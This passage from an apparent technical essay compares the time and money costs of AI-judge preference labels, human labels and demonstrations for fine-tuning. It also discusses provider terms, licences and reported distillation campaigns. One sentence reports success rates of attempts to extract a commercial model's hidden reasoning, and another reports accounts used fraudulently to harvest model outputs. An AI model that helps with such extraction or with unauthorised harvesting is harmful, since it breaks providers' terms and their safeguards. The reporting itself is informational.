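Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's 2024 annotation for *Tulu 3* at about $10,000. That is 3.7 cents for each of the 271,000 prompts, compared with 0.8 cents for judging one pair in the budget. Much of the difference comes from how much the judge had to read, because GPT-4o rated whole sets of responses on four aspects. If each prompt has four 500-token responses and each aspect takes a separate call, the judge reads about 10,000 tokens per prompt and writes about 800. The same job would cost roughly $7,600 with Opus 5.5 at today's batch price and $190 with Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

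Geng and colleagues also estimate that generating the data with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6% of the original computation. In the budget, that model needs 4.3% as many operations as the 70-billion-parameter one. The two figures are consistent if the original pool averaged about 50 billion parameters and both recipes generated the same number of responses. That is plausible, since the pool contained models of several sizes.

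The best-known cost comparison of human and AI labels is out of date. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. The AI estimate covers two model calls per pair, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, at GPT-4's price of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. With Opus 5.5 in batch mode, the same label would cost less than half a cent.

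The human figure came from Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification. The estimate assumes that comparing two summaries costs no more per word than classifying a document, and it leaves out training the annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge. Even so, the gap has probably widened since, because model prices have fallen while, as Lambert notes, the cost of human labour has stayed roughly flat. He puts AI feedback at less than $0.01 per prompt, which on his figures is at least 100 times cheaper than a human label.

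For small projects, time may matter more than price, and operation counts are a poor way to estimate it. In the original experiments, training on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes with DITTO and 2 minutes with SFT. Sampling was the bottleneck, even though generating 280 responses of 500 tokens would take only about 20 seconds at the processor speed assumed above.

### When demonstrations are cheaper than labels

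Suppose $n$ demonstrations, each taking $t_d$ minutes to write, improve a model as much as $m$ labelled pairs, each taking $t_c$ minutes to compare. The demonstrations are cheaper if

$$n\,t_d < m\,t_c$$

If the same person would write demonstrations and label pairs, their hourly wage doesn't affect the relative cost. If a researcher needs five minutes to write an email and 30 seconds to compare two drafts, a demonstration has to be more useful than ten labelled pairs to justify the time. For a legal report that takes eight hours to write and half an hour to compare with another, it has to be more useful than 16. Long documents don't necessarily favour labelling, because they take longer to read as well as to write.

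In the DITTO test on one person's unusual emails, four demonstrations beat 500 labelled pairs. At the researcher's speeds, writing the demonstrations would take 20 minutes, while labelling the pairs would take more than four hours. If 40 pairs had been enough, the two methods would have taken the same time. If the researcher already has suitable emails, she only has to choose them, so demonstrations almost certainly take less time.

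An AI judge changes the calculation, because most of the human work comes at the start. Let $S$ be the time to set up and test a judge for the first task, $s$ the time to check it on each further task, and $d$ the time to write demonstrations for one task. When $d$ is greater than $s$, demonstrations take less time as long as the number of tasks $K$ satisfies

$$K < \frac{S - s}{d - s}$$

Suppose the researcher uses synthetic preference data. She spends an hour on a rubric and 200 minutes labelling 400 short pairs for the first kind of email, then 20 minutes checking 40 pairs for each additional kind. If she instead builds comparisons from the model's own outputs, she spends 35 minutes writing seven demonstrations for every kind, including the first. The two methods take the same total time, 560 minutes, for 16 kinds of email.

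| Number of tasks or users | Demonstrations | Judge, one person's tasks | Judge, a different standard for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 minutes | 4.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 16 | 9 hours | 9 hours | 69 hours |
| 100 | 58 hours | 37 hours | 433 hours |

The last column assumes that each user has to write a rubric and test the judge from scratch, so demonstrations take less time however many users there are. If all the users share one standard, such as a company's style for customer support, one tested judge or one set of demonstrations can serve everyone, and adding users takes no extra time. These figures count only people's time and assume that both methods work equally well, which has to be tested for each task.

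Separate models also take longer to set up. Training 100 personal models with DITTO takes 25 hours, at 15 minutes each, and each model needs its own test for lost abilities and weakened safety. Putting the examples in a strong model's prompt avoids both the training and the tests. Seven emails of 150 tokens each add about 0.4 cents to each new email at Opus 5.5's standard price, or about $4 for 1,000 emails, so few methods would be cheaper for one person's correspondence.

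### Restrictions on using a model's outputs

A provider's terms can rule out using its model to generate preference data, even if that method looks cheap. Tiwari (2026) reports in *Learning or Extraction?* that major AI providers prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing systems. A general chatbot sold to the public would probably count as competing, while a private tool for drafting one researcher's emails might not, depending on the contract's wording. The developer should check the contract before generating any data, and again if she decides to sell the model.

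Using a strong model only as a judge still counts as distillation under OpenAI's description. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes distillation as one model learning from data that another produced. Its examples include answers, reasoning and "judgments about which answers are better and why". That covers preference labels, even when the trained model wrote both responses. OpenAI objects to *unauthorised* distillation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another model. A developer with written permission would fall outside that definition.

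Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) similarly calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and says laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar allegations against six Chinese companies, including those three, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), which also describes distillation as a useful research technique.

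Providers are now enforcing these rules more strictly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90–99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. These are Anthropic's own figures. A developer whose legitimate project sends thousands of similar requests still has some reason to ask permission first, because losing her account halfway through would leave her with an unfinished dataset.

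Reasoning is especially hard to obtain from commercial models. In an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Lambert says developers who want to train on reasoning increasingly use open models, where they can see all of it.

United States law gives providers less protection than their terms might suggest. Tiwari explains that copyright requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a model's outputs. The terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so someone who gets the outputs from a third party may breach no contract. This could matter for developers who download public preference data containing a commercial model's responses, although such datasets usually have their own licences. Scale might also matter. A court found it improper for a bot to copy 43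 million insurance quotes from a public website, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Tiwari considers it an open question whether that reasoning could apply to use that a provider expressly permits.

Demonstrations might raise these issues if they began as a commercial model's drafts, as many in the DITTO study did, but not if an expert wrote them unaided.

Models with downloadable weights are often less restrictive, but their licences vary. Apache 2.0, a common choice, allows commercial use and sets no conditions on a model's outputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence allows developers to train other models on Llama 3.1's outputs, but the name of any such model they release must begin with "Llama". Licences can differ even within a family. The most successful small-model recipe used Qwen 2.5 3B to write the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write the rejected ones. The 1.5B model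 has an Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3B model has a research licence that excludes commercial use, so a company would need permission or a different model to follow the recipe.
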